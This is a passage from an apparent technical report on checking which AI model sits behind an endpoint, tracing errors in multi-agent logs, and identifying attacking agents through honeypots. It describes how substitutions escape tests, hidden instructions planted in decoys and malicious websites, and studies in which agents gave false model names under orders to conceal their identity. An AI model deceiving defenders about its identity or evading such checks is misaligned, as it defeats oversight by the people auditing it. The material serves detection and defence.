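For example, suppose the reference returns "blue sky" and "blue sea", and the endpoint returns "grey sky" and "grey sea". The two replies within each sample share one token, so both within-sample averages are 1. Of the four pairs between the samples, two share one token and two share none, so the between-sample average is 0.5. The score is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.

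The checker can judge whether a score of 1 is high by shuffling the replies between the two samples and recalculating the score many times. If the source makes no difference, the real score should look like the shuffled ones. These four replies can form two pairs in only three ways, and two of those ways give a score of 1, so four replies are far too few to show a difference, even though the endpoint seems to return grey more often.

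Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten replies each, and set their test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. With this many samples, it detected quantised and watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples. The training examples didn't have to resemble the test prompts, since fine-tuning on code also changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles.

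The test can distinguish models with different tokenisers if it compares characters instead of tokens. Among 13 models, this version detected about three in four substitutions within the Llama family and all other substitutions.

### Comparing one-word answers

Bruckner's test of one-word answers, described earlier, needs less text. To calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two models' answers, the checker averages the two distributions, measures how far each is from this average, and takes the mean of the two distances. If one model always answers "heads" to a coin-flip question and another answers "heads" half the time, the average distribution is 75% heads and the divergence is 0.31.

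Reducing the number of question and language combinations from forty to sixteen raised the equal error rate only from 7.3% to 9.5%. Each combination takes about 15 queries, so a check with sixteen takes about 240. Such a check costs between a fraction of a cent and a few cents, so an insurer could afford to run it every day. The whole study of 165 models cost $34.44.

Bruckner's test excluded models that always reason before they answer, because their final word comes from a different process. The test also requires a reference that the checker trusts. Using a different provider's copy of the same model as the reference reduced the chance that a genuine copy would score closer to the reference than a different model would, from 97.1% to 88.0%.

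### Comparing choices of tool

Some agent endpoints return no text when the model calls a tool, only the tool's name and inputs. Wang and colleagues therefore developed AgentProv, which compares tool choices. Each of its 20 tasks offers several tools that would do the job equally well, such as three calendars for scheduling a meeting. The method shuffles the tools' order and gives them descriptions of similar length, so that the choice depends mainly on the model's preferences.

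The checker runs each task 50 times each on the reference and the endpoint. If the reference picks the three calendars 80%, 20% and 0% of the time, and the endpoint picks them 50%, 50% and 0%, the differences are 0.3, −0.3 and 0. The method adds up their squares, which gives 0.18 for this task, then combines the results from all the tasks. The checker shuffles the choices between the two samples to estimate how large a total chance alone would produce.

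AgentProv told all 630 pairs of models apart and accepted all 36 models when it compared them with themselves. MET did equally well, so choices of tool offer no advantage when everything except the model stays the same. The difference appears when a host adds a hidden system prompt. Wang and colleagues added three such prompts to five small models and counted how many of the unchanged models each test rejected:

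| Added system prompt | MET | RUT | LLMmap, adapted | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| About 50 tokens of customer-service instructions | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Five small models are too few to give precise error rates, but the problem is likely to matter in practice. Wang and colleagues also checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. They compared the number of input tokens each endpoint reported with the number that the model's official format would produce. The counts differed for 44% of the endpoints, and some of these had added hidden system prompts.

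Whether to ignore such a prompt depends on what the insurer wants to know. If the host tells the assessor to interpret policies strictly, the model is still the right one, but its decisions on claims may change. AgentProv could accept the component because its tool choices are the same, while MET might detect the difference in its text. The insurer would do better to use both tests.

A host can also swap the model for only some requests. Wang and colleagues tested this by mixing GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. AgentProv detected the mixture when GPT-4o handled up to 40% of requests, but not when it handled half. A mixture of GPT-5.4 and its mini version escaped detection when GPT-5.4 handled only 40%. Wang and colleagues point out that such a host still has to pay for many genuine answers, but it could save money on half its traffic or more.

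### Checking ordinary outputs

A host that recognises the test queries could send only those to the genuine model. A test that works on any output would avoid this problem. *AuthPrint* (Yao and Juarez) describes such a test for image generators, intended for cases where a provider replaces a model after an auditor has certified it.

During certification, the auditor secretly chooses some pixel positions and generates many images with the model. The auditor then trains a neural network to predict the values of those pixels from the whole image. The network learns patterns specific to the certified model, so it makes larger errors on images from another generator. A customer can later submit any image, and the auditor accepts it if the prediction error is below a threshold.

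Yao and Juarez set the threshold to accept 95% of genuine images, so one rejected image is not enough to accuse a provider. With 16 or 32 secret pixels, almost no images from altered versions of StyleGAN2 passed, even when the versions differed only in their training data or in how the developers had varied that data. The method was less accurate for Stable Diffusion, partly because generating images for training took much longer.

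### Audits of commercial endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving four Llama models and flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had released. Some differed from those weights more than a different model would have. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would produce only one or two alarms among 31 faithful endpoints, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. They may not all have been model substitutions, since the test also responds to quantisation, watermarks and errors in the sampling software.

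*Real Money, Fake Models*, a more recent study of a riskier part of the market, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the resellers. The study audited eight models at each of three popular resellers (the 24 endpoints mentioned earlier). LLMmap matched 11 of these endpoints (45.83%) to the wrong model. Another three matched the right model, but at a distance more than 25% greater than the official endpoint's.

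Some mismatches look like attempts to save money. Two endpoints advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and two advertised as DeepSeek's reasoning model resembled the version without reasoning. But four of the 11 mismatches point to a larger or newer model than the one advertised. At one reseller, GPT-4o-mini looked like GPT-4o, and at another, GPT-5-mini looked like GPT-5. Two endpoints for Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reseller would gain little by secretly supplying a better model, so these cases may be routing mistakes, unannounced upgrades or errors by LLMmap.

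To estimate the error rates, the researchers set up six endpoints, three of which served a known substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of trials and missed substitutes in 5%. For MET, the rates were 4.7% and 18.7%. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one alarm on average, so LLMmap's measured error rate can't explain 11 alarms. However, real resellers may add prompts or settings that the experiment lacked, and the result can't be extended to the 14 resellers the researchers didn't test in this way.

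Bruckner also found differences between hosts on OpenRouter. Of 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of comparisons between different models. The other 95% of those comparisons also exceed this threshold, so Bruckner overstates the result when he describes the ten pairs as differing more than two distinct models typically do. For example, GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI were 0.392 apart, while the median for different models was 0.463. The most extreme pair, two hosts of Llama 3.2 3B, did exceed the median, at 0.716.

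Wang and colleagues' audit of nine OpenRouter endpoints shows how much the verdict can depend on the test. MET rejected eight endpoints, RUT seven and AgentProv two. Five of the nine showed signs of a hidden system prompt. Only the hosting companies know what the endpoints were running, so the audit can't show which test was right.

### How many alarms are right

An alarm's reliability depends on how common real changes are. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 endpoints served a substitute, and two in five alarms were correct. If only 20 did, Bruckner's test would raise about 19 true alarms and 72 false ones at the same 7.3% error rates, so only one in five would be correct.

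The same alarm would be much more convincing among dubious resellers. If 45.83% of 1,000 endpoints served a substitute, the test would raise about 425 true alarms and 40 false ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be correct. An insurer therefore has less reason to believe an alarm about an established host than one about an anonymous reseller.

Retesting helps if the errors are due to chance. If the insurer retested the 91 flagged endpoints with fresh questions and the errors were independent, about 17 true alarms and five false ones would remain, so about three in four would be right. But if a hidden system prompt caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause another. Using a different kind of test, or first measuring how much honest hosts of the same model differ, would help more than repeating the same test.

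Regular monitoring has a similar problem. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 days, if each day's result is independent of the others. The insurer could set a stricter threshold or require several alarms in a row, but it would then take longer to notice a real change.

### Changes with innocent causes

Even a correct alarm can have an innocent cause. A host may quantise the model to serve it more cheaply, and may say so. It may move the model to different hardware, process requests in larger batches or add a system prompt. It may also start watermarking its text, perhaps to comply with the European rules described above. Gao and colleagues included the green-list watermark among the alterations their test should detect, so watermarking could set off an alarm without any change to the weights.

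Some changes are simply faults. While collecting his data, Bruckner found that one model's only provider returned a server error for every question about numbers but answered all the others normally. Some other providers ignored his instruction to turn reasoning off, which affected 14 combinations of model and provider. He excluded the 0.76% of responses that contained unwanted reasoning. An automated check that didn't look for unwanted reasoning could have mistaken this fault for a different model.

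The tests can't show intent, because a deliberate substitution and a routing mistake can produce the same answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* calls it a "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint's fingerprint matches a model other than the one advertised, but states that the phrase doesn't establish the operator's intent. To establish that, the insurer would need other evidence, such as the host's deployment records or its contract with a supplier.

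A change doesn't have to be harmful, either. In Le Merrer and Trédan's experiments, quantising one classifier slightly raised its accuracy, from 98.49% to 98.51%. Conversely, a component can pass an identity check and still perform badly. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, and at one of them the match was almost as close as for Google's own endpoint. Yet accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% at all three, compared with 83.8% at the official endpoint. MET found no difference with competition mathematics problems as prompts, but it rejected all three endpoints with harmful requests.

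The researchers could not determine why the medical scores fell. The three resellers each agreed with the official endpoint on between 49.57% and 49.65% of questions, and such similar rates may point to a shared supplier or setting. A hospital that had checked only the model's identity would have missed the problem. The insurer can check for harm directly by running a set of past claims with known correct decisions through the assessor at regular intervals and after every alarm.

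## Tracing an error to the component that produced it

Running past claims through the assessor shows how often it errs, but not whether it caused the mistake in one particular letter. The insurer offered a claimant 4,100 euros on a repair bill of 1,400, and it wants to know which component to fix. People call this "attribution", but the word covers three different questions:

- *Authorship*: which component wrote this passage?
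- *Contribution*: which component's output changed the outcome?
- *Cause*: why did that component err?

Suppose the reader extracted 1,400 correctly, the assessor decided on 4,100, and the writer put that figure in the letter. The error came from the assessor, and its cause might be two swapped digits, a misleading policy passage from the search tool, or a cheaper model that the host had substituted. A signature in the letter would identify only the model that wrote the text, so it would point to the writer.

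### Finding the error in a complete log

If the insurer has kept every message between the components, it already knows which component wrote each one. A signature could still help it check that the assessor's messages came from the right model. Finding the message that caused the error in the letter is harder, because later components may have repeated, corrected or ignored an earlier mistake.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task with 184 logs of failed runs. 126 logs come from teams of agents that software had assembled for a single question, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents. Each log has a label naming the responsible agent and the *decisive error*, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success once the later steps had adjusted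 to it.

In the insurer's case, correcting the assessor's figure would have fixed the letter. The writer could also have fixed it by detecting the mismatch with the repair bill. The benchmark's rule would attribute the error to the assessor because its step came first, although the insurer might find it easier to add a check to the writer.

The labels are human judgements about what would have happened. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours on the logs, were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and settled those by discussion. People agree less often on long runs. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which uses a similar definition, agreement between annotators was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120 steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that a run may contain other poor steps besides the one labelled decisive,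 so a method can score lower for identifying a real mistake.

Zhang and colleagues asked language models to find the decisive error in a log, either by reading the whole log at once or by judging one step at a time until they found a mistake. With GPT-4o, reading the whole log was the most accurate way to identify the agent responsible (53.5%). Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, with 14.2% accuracy compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

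Later results are much better. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, reran the original methods with newer models and compared them with their own:

| Model and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| GLM-5.2, whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.2, one step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% |
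| GLM-5.2, DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The first three rows give equal weight to the two kinds of system, while the last three pool all the logs, so small differences between the two sets of rows mean little. But using a newer model alone evidently helped less than using a better method.

DeFA first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces where their content came from and how later steps used it, and uses a model to choose the decisive error from this map. In one example, a browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant compared two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reported that they shared five films, when they actually shared six. The table contained the missing film and step 19 only repeated the wrong count, so the decisive error was the assistant's comparison at step 16.

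*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction explicit by labelling steps as sources of an error, carriers that pass it on, or symptoms that expose it. To choose between the final candidates, the method asks a language model whether repairing each step would have prevented the failure. It doesn't rerun the system to check, so the model's answer is an untested prediction.

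On 300 text runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, DeFA found the right step 80.3% of the time. This benchmark is easier, since GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% on it just by reading the whole log. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This makes the labels more reliable, but inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

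Who&When Pro also tests whether methods can identify the type of error, such as a hallucination or a wrong input to a tool. Identifying the type is a small step towards finding the cause, yet DeFA's best score was only 41.0%. Even with a complete log, current methods are far better at locating an error than at classifying it.

### When only the final text survives

The methods above don't work without logs. A company may refuse to share its logs with a customer, or someone may paste an answer into an email and lose the link to the system that wrote it. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose putting the record of authorship into the text itself. Their method, Implicit Execution Tracing, is a watermark with a separate key for each agent:

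1. Each agent has its own key, and a trusted auditor keeps a register of all the keys.
2. While an agent writes, its software slightly raises or lowers the logits of the possible next tokens. The key determines the pattern of these changes, and a shuffle of the vocabulary, which depends on the key and the preceding text, determines which token receives which change.
3. The auditor later repeats the shuffles for every key, and looks up how much each agent's software would have raised or lowered each token in the text. The auditor averages these values over a window of 64 tokens, then slides the window along the text 16 tokens at a time.
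4. A change-point detector uses these averages to find where one agent's text ends and another's begins.
5. Each segment between two boundaries receives the label of the agent with the strongest score.

To see why the fourth step works, suppose the true author's key scores 0.3 on average and all other keys score 0. In a window of only the assessor's text, the assessor's key leads by 0.3. In a window split evenly between the assessor's text and the writer's, both keys score 0.15 and neither leads. The detector keeps a running total of how far the lead is above or below its average for the segment. It places a boundary where this total is furthest from zero, if that distance exceeds a threshold.

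Nian and colleagues tested the method on conversations between four, five or six agents, all running Llama-3.1-8B and arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 samples for each of the nine combinations. The method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. They also measured intersection over union, which is the number of tokens correctly assigned to an agent divided by the number that the agent wrote, was assigned, or both. It averaged between 0.814 and 0.843.

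GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned at most about 32% of tokens correctly when they did the same task from the unmarked wording alone. But a statistical comparison of the text with a prototype for each agent reached 73% to 77% without any watermark. Giving each agent an ordinary green-list watermark with its own key produced 79% to 83%. So most of the method's accuracy doesn't depend on its particular kind of watermark.

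The watermark had no clear effect on how well the agents did arithmetic and school mathematics, but each test had only 100 problems and may have missed a modest loss. Ordinary editing weakened the watermark slightly. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by 5.3%, even though the auditor knew the true boundaries in this test.

Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from Who&When logs, used their method to restore the names, and asked a model to find the responsible agent. The model was right at most 4.2% of the time without the restored names and 21.5% to 24.5% of the time with them. Even the higher range is below the 29.1% that Zhang and colleagues give for random guessing on these automatically assembled teams, so the restored names did not make the diagnosis useful.

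The claim that the method loses little accuracy when the logs are intact is also questionable, because it may rest on a comparison between two different models. The comparison figures for intact logs are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues obtained with GPT-4o, but Nian and colleagues name Llama-3.1-8B in their appendix as the model they used.

The approach works only if every agent runs the watermarking software honestly with its own key and the auditor holds the register. Nian and colleagues don't consider an agent that suppresses its mark or imitates another's. If the assessor's host hasn't installed the software, the assessor's text has no mark for the auditor to find.

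### Why short passages fail

Any such method is less reliable on short texts. The 200-token letter in the earlier green-list example, with 65% green tokens, had a z-score of 4.24. A 25-token sentence with the same share would score only 1.5, which unmarked text would reach about 7% of the time. At that share, a text needs 178 tokens to reach the threshold of 4.

Implicit Execution Tracing can use windows of 64 tokens because its task is easier. It assumes that one of a few registered agents wrote the text and only has to choose the best match, with help from neighbouring windows. Smaller and larger windows both gave worse results. For four agents in a chain, token accuracy was 86% with 64-token windows and 81% with 16-token windows, where chance has more influence. Two runs with 256-token windows, which can cover several agents' text, gave 77% and 64%.

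If the writer copied one 25-token sentence from the assessor into its letter, the sentence would fill less than half of a 64-token window. The auditor would probably attribute the whole window to the writer, even though the copied sentence still carried the assessor's mark.

### Marking choices of action

Agents often produce actions instead of text, and the log may keep little of what the model wrote. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes "Alice bookmarked a post with the tag #TravelInspiration". The software turns this into two actions, bookmarking and tagging, and discards most of the tokens that could have carried a watermark. In the claims system, the assessor's reasoning might become a single command to approve a payment.

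AgentMark therefore marks the choice between actions. At each step, the model gives each available action a probability. The software then uses a secret key and a short message, such as the agent's identity number, to pick an action without changing how likely each one is to be chosen.

Suppose the assessor gives "approve" a probability of 0.5, "ask for documents" 0.3 and "refuse" 0.2. The software arranges these into three groups:

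- "approve" alone, which it uses 20% of the time
- "approve" and "ask for documents", which it uses 20% of the time
- all three actions, which it uses 60% of the time

The key determines the group. After a keyed shift that makes every action in the group equally likely, the message determines which one the software takes. The probability of "approve" is still 0.5 (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2), and the other two actions also keep their probabilities. A group of two actions can encode one bit of the message, but a group of one can't encode any of it.

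Huang and colleagues tested AgentMark in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and ToolBench, where agents choose among many real-world software tools. AgentMark carried an average of 25.5 bits per task in familiar ALFWorld settings and 4.9 in ToolBench. Each bit beyond the length of the message roughly halves the risk of a false match, and eight extra bits kept that risk below 1%. By this estimate, checking a ten-bit identity number would take 18 bits, which would require one typical ALFWorld task or about four ToolBench tasks.

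The checker needs the recorded choices, their probabilities and the exact context of each decision to read the message. When Huang and colleagues reworded what the agent had observed without changing its meaning, the checker recovered the right bits at only 16.84% of the steps. AgentMark therefore can't replace a missing log, although it can tolerate some missing steps.

*TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts two marks in the log of an agent's actions. The first affects which action the agent takes, using the same kind of draw as the Gumbel-max watermark described earlier but choosing among actions instead of tokens. The second affects how many records follow each action. At positions set by a key, the software adds a record that gives the agent no new information and triggers no extra tool call. Gao and colleagues expect a reseller to edit the log, so they designed one mark to survive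 deletions and the other to survive rewording.

Both papers compared their marks with a simpler method that biases the agent towards a secret "green" set of actions. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

| Experiments | Tasks | No mark | Biased choices | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentMark | ALFWorld, familiar settings | 89.5% | 78.8% | 89.3% |
| AgentMark | ALFWorld, new settings | 96.8% | 94.5% | 97.5% |
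| AgentMark | ToolBench | 59.9% | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| TRACE | ALFWorld, familiar settings | 82.4% | 74.3% | 83.6% |
| TRACE | ALFWorld, new settings | 81.3% | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| TRACE | ToolBench | 77.2% | 77.6% | 76.6% |

Neither new method noticeably reduced task completion, but biasing the choices clearly did in familiar ALFWorld settings. A wrong action can do more damage than a slightly worse word in a text, because it can send an agent off course for the rest of the task. TRACE's main drawback is a longer log, with 11 or 12 extra records per ALFWorld task.

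These marks work only when the agent has a choice of actions, just as text watermarks need a choice of words. With TRACE's first mark, an unmarked decision scores 1 on average, and a marked choice between two equally likely actions averages 1.5. About 40 such choices would raise the total three standard deviations above chance. If the agent has only one sensible action, the average score is 1 with or without the mark.

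ALFWorld tasks had 23 to 25 decisions each. At a false-match rate of 1%, the first mark identified the agent from a single task 87% to 94% of the time, and the second 85% to 86%. ToolBench tasks had only about 1.4 usable decisions each, so one task was not enough to identify the agent. With ten tasks combined, the second mark identified the agent every time.

Neither method would mark the insurer's wrong figure, 4,100. AgentMark could mark the assessor's decision to approve the claim, but the model generates the amount after that decision, as an input to the approval command. The insurer could use the mark to show that this assessor approved the claim, but would still have to find out where the amount came from.

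### When the writer rewords the assessor's mistake

Suppose the assessor sends the writer a short note, "Amount payable: EUR 4,100", and the writer turns it into "We are pleased to offer you 4,100 euros towards the repair of your vehicle." The writer produced the wording, so the letter carries its fingerprint and, if the writer adds one, its watermark. A perfect authorship test would correctly attribute every sentence to the writer, even though the amount came from the assessor. If that amount is wrong, replacing the writer would not fix the error.

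If the insurer has kept the assessor's note, it can run a *counterfactual test*, which changes one thing and checks whether the outcome changes. It could correct the note to 1,400 and rerun the writer. If the letter now offers 1,400, the wrong figure came through the note. The insurer could also give the unchanged note to a different writer. If the new letter still offers 4,100, replacing the writer would not have helped. The insurer can then repeat the test one step back by giving the assessor the reader's original output.

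Because models sample at random, a single rerun can mislead. Suppose the assessor makes this mistake in only one of 50 attempts at the same claim. If the insurer changes the writer's instructions and reruns the whole chain once, the letter will probably be correct, and the new instructions will seem to have fixed the error. The insurer can avoid this by keeping the assessor's recorded note fixed while it tests the writer. To test the assessor, the insurer has to run the claim many times with and without a change and compare how often the error appears.

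Researchers also use such tests to build better training data. In *AgenTracer* (2025), an analysing agent that knew the right answer corrected steps in failed runs to find the decisive error. The researchers also inserted errors into successful runs, and the two methods together produced more than 2,000 labelled examples.

Even a successful counterfactual test may not reveal the cause. If the assessor returns 4,100 whenever it receives a certain policy passage, the passage may be confusing or the model may handle it badly. To find out which, the insurer could remove the passage, reword it or send the same input to the developer's own endpoint. If only the host's endpoint makes the mistake, the insurer would have reason to run the checks for swapped and altered components described earlier. A mismatch in those checks would still not prove that the substitute caused the error, because the genuine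 model might make the same one.

### When several models decide together

Rewording hides the assessor's contribution behind the writer's text, but an ensemble can hide a model's contribution without any rewording. Suppose the insurer replaces its single assessor with three models that each estimate the probability that the policy covers a claim. The system averages the three estimates and pays if the average is above 0.5.

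For one claim, the models return 0.90, 0.40 and 0.35. The average is 0.55, so the system pays. Without the first model, the average would be 0.375, and the system would refuse. Leaving out the second model gives 0.625 and leaving out the third gives 0.65, so the system would still pay. By this test, the decision depends on the first model alone.

But 0.55 can't be traced to any one model. Many other sets of three numbers have the same average, so it doesn't show which model was the most confident. The number came directly from the software that calculated the average, and that software worked correctly. If the log contains only the average, the insurer can't recover the first model's part in the decision from it. It would have to run all three models again, which would help only if they returned similar numbers.

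The result also depends on which counterfactual the insurer chooses. If the second model had returned 0.20 instead of 0.40, the average would have fallen to about 0.48 and the system would have refused. So a different answer from the second model could also have changed the decision, although leaving the model out would not have. The insurer should decide before running the test whether to remove a model or change its answer.

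Leaving out one model at a time can also miss a shared contribution. Suppose three models give estimates of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30, which average 0.70. Removing either of the first two lowers the average to 0.60 without changing the decision, so neither seems to matter, but removing both leaves 0.30 and reverses the decision. An insurer that suspects a shared mistake would have to test combinations of models.

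None of these tests shows that the decision was wrong. If the policy covers the claim, the first model was right and the other two were wrong. To identify an error, the insurer needs to know the correct answer as well as the reason for the decision.

### What a signature adds to an explanation

An explanation of a decision has to connect the inputs to the outcome. A signature supplies only one part of that connection, the identity of the model that produced a piece of text or a series of actions. This can still be useful when the components belong to different companies, because a surviving watermark could show that a disputed paragraph came from the writer's provider even if neither company will share its logs. When a log is available, a signature can also show that an entry labelled "assessor" came from a different model.

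To trace contributions, the insurer should record what each component received and returned, including the passages the search tool found and each model's estimate before averaging. It should record the model version, instructions and sampling settings too, because it may need them to rerun a step. If a host has withdrawn the old version of the assessor, the insurer can no longer test why that version produced a wrong note, though it can still test how the writer responds to a corrected one.

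Automated diagnosis may be more useful for finding recurring faults than for settling one dispute. In the Magentic-One logs, all three methods tested by Zhang and colleagues identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, although they were often wrong about individual runs. An insurer with hundreds of faulty letters could use such results to decide which component to examine first. It would still need to rerun the disputed claim before blaming that component's supplier for the 4,100 euros.

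## Identifying the model behind an intrusion or a leak

The insurer still hasn't identified what is probing its claims system from outside. The agent has a model, a harness that the model runs in, and an *operator*, the person or organisation that set the agent running. Evidence that identifies one of these may reveal nothing about the other two.

If someone steals a developer's weights, the developer may find a suspicious model on a download site or behind a rival's endpoint and want to know whether it is a copy of its own model. The developer can query the suspicious model as often as it likes, whereas the insurer has only what the intruder sends.

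### What a defender can observe

The insurer sees only the agent's requests and their timing, any text or passwords it submits, and the commands it runs if it gets into a server. The insurer can't see the agent's instructions, the model's replies or anything that happens on the attacker's own machine. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) calls this setting *blind and passive*. It is blind because the defender sees only the effects of the model's output, and passive because the defender can't question the model.

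Most methods for recognising a model on a cooperative service are no use here. LLMmap sends the model chosen questions and reads the replies. LIDAR and AgentTrace give the agent its tasks, but an intruder takes its tasks from someone else. CAPTA is more usable because a website can present CAPTA's questions as a verification step, but an intruder has no reason to answer them unless it expects to gain something.

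Ediga and Chattopadhyay's *Trace* (2026), which is unrelated to the TRACE marks described earlier, instead identifies a model's family from the commands an attacking agent runs on a decoy server. Pasquini and colleagues report that it identified the right family in 98% of sessions, but under narrow conditions. The experiment covered seven models, each from a different family, so the method never had to tell two versions of the same model apart. All the sessions came from a single hacking exercise without variations, and the test sessions resembled the training sessions. The insurer doesn't know the intruder's orders, so it can't count on its training sessions resembling the real intrusion as closely.

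### Decoys that ask for something in return

A *honeypot* is a decoy system that a defender sets up for intruders to attack. Pasquini and colleagues built honeypot services that offer something an intruder wants, such as credentials, but require the intruder to complete a plausible procedure first. In one step, the intruder must give the name of its model, supposedly so that the service can connect. In another, it must write a few lines of prose, like the change records that many companies require before they release a key.

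The researchers also tried hiding an instruction in the decoy that told the agent to identify itself. They tested this with five models, and none gave its true name in any of the 30 runs. All the agents recognised the instruction as an attempt to manipulate them, and many concluded that they were in a honeypot. When the name was part of the procedure, the same five models gave their true names in 14 of 15 runs.

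The main experiment used 15 models, mostly in three popular harnesses. Each attack had one of seven aims, such as finding vulnerabilities, copying sensitive data or getting in unnoticed, each worded five ways. Across three decoy services, the agents gave a name in 95% of runs, but in 32% they gave at least one false name. In one run, Grok-4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 69 differently written names and gave its true name only once.

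Most of the false names are placeholders or the names of retired models. On one of the services, 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers therefore listed the usual false names and accepted the first plausible name that wasn't on the list. This identified the model correctly in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for accepting the first name given. However, the method would reject the true name of an agent running on one of the listed models.

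If no name is usable, the method counts the overlapping fragments of two to five characters in the agent's prose, giving less weight to fragments that occur in most texts. It then averages the results over everything the agent wrote and picks the model with the most similar stored profile.

Two of the services collected both names and prose. The table gives the share of runs in which each kind of evidence identified the right model, with the range covering the two services:

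| Evidence | Familiar tasks and harnesses | New type of task | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 88–90% | 88–90% | 88–90% |
| Prose only | 45–54% | 36–54% | 41–51% |
| Name, or prose if no name is usable | 91–92% | 91–92% | 90–92% |

The 90% to 92% in the bottom row therefore depends mostly on agents giving their own names, and the prose adds only two or three percentage points. Prose alone is far better than guessing, which would be right 7% of the time, but the results vary widely between models. With the services pooled, prose alone correctly identified Grok-4.6 in 81% of runs and GLM-5.3 in 21%.

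Identification from prose alone was also much less accurate than the 98% reported for Trace, but the task was harder because the 15 models included close relatives, such as two versions of DeepSeek V4, and the aims and harnesses varied. Pasquini and colleagues recorded commands on one of their services but haven't yet tried to identify models from them, so the comparison doesn't show that prose is less revealing than commands.

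Researchers can add a new model to the list after a few trial attacks, without retraining. Pasquini and colleagues call this an open-set method, but the prose classifier cannot return "none of these", so only a declared name can reveal an unlisted model. In a small trial on the open internet, a decoy recorded an attacker that the researchers identified as DeepSeek-V4.1 in a harness called DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in their experiments.

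### Agents with orders to conceal their identity

An operator who knows about such decoys can tell the agent to give a false name. Pasquini and colleagues tested this with six models on one service and one type of task. In the system prompt, they told each agent never to reveal what it was and to name a particular other model instead.

The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs and their own in the other 8%. Since the method trusts any plausible name, its accuracy fell to 8% as well. The prose was hardly affected, and on its own it identified 77% of the disguised agents, compared with 81% of the same models without the instruction. (These figures are higher than those in the table partly because the classifier had already seen all the harnesses and tasks.)

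The researchers propose accepting a name only if the defender has a profile for that model, and otherwise identifying the model from its prose. This raised accuracy on the disguised agents from 8% to 79%, but only because all three false names in the experiment belonged to models without a profile. An operator could just as easily choose the name of a well-known model that the defender has profiled, which the method would accept. The defender would do better to check the name against the prose and treat a mismatch as a sign of disguise.

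The instruction also covered only the agent's identity. The researchers didn't ask the agents to change their style or have another model rewrite their prose, so the 77% may not hold against a more careful disguise.

### Recognising the harness

The harness affects what an agent writes much less than the model does, so Pasquini and colleagues looked for fixed patterns in how the harness operates. For example, some harnesses shorten passwords and keys before the model reads them. If a decoy displays a key and the agent later tries to use a shortened version, the harness probably shortened it. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow command and whether they run several commands at once or one after another.

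The researchers read the source code of about twenty harnesses to find out how each behaves, then wrote rules to narrow down the candidates. They tested the rules on four harnesses, running six models in total, and identified the right harness in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs, the rules gave a firm answer, which was always correct. Most of the other correct answers relied on weaker clues that could have come from the model itself, such as commands issued one at a time. The best result was 96%, for Claude Code, but only Claude Opus 5 ran in that harness, so this result may partly reflect the model's behaviour rather than the harness's.

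*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a way to separate the effects of the model from those of the software in agents that browse the web. It ran three open-source agents on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so that differences between them would come from the software. It then recorded how each agent set up encrypted connections, what its web requests looked like and how it used the pages. The experiment couldn't separate the two effects for the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because each ran on its own company's model.

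Attackers can use this kind of information too. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a website that recognises a visiting agent's model could choose an attack known to work on it. Their scenario assumes the site's operator already knows the visitor is an agent. If the insurer sent its own agents to look up prices on repair shops' websites, a malicious site could tailor its hidden instructions to the agents' model.

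### From the model to an account

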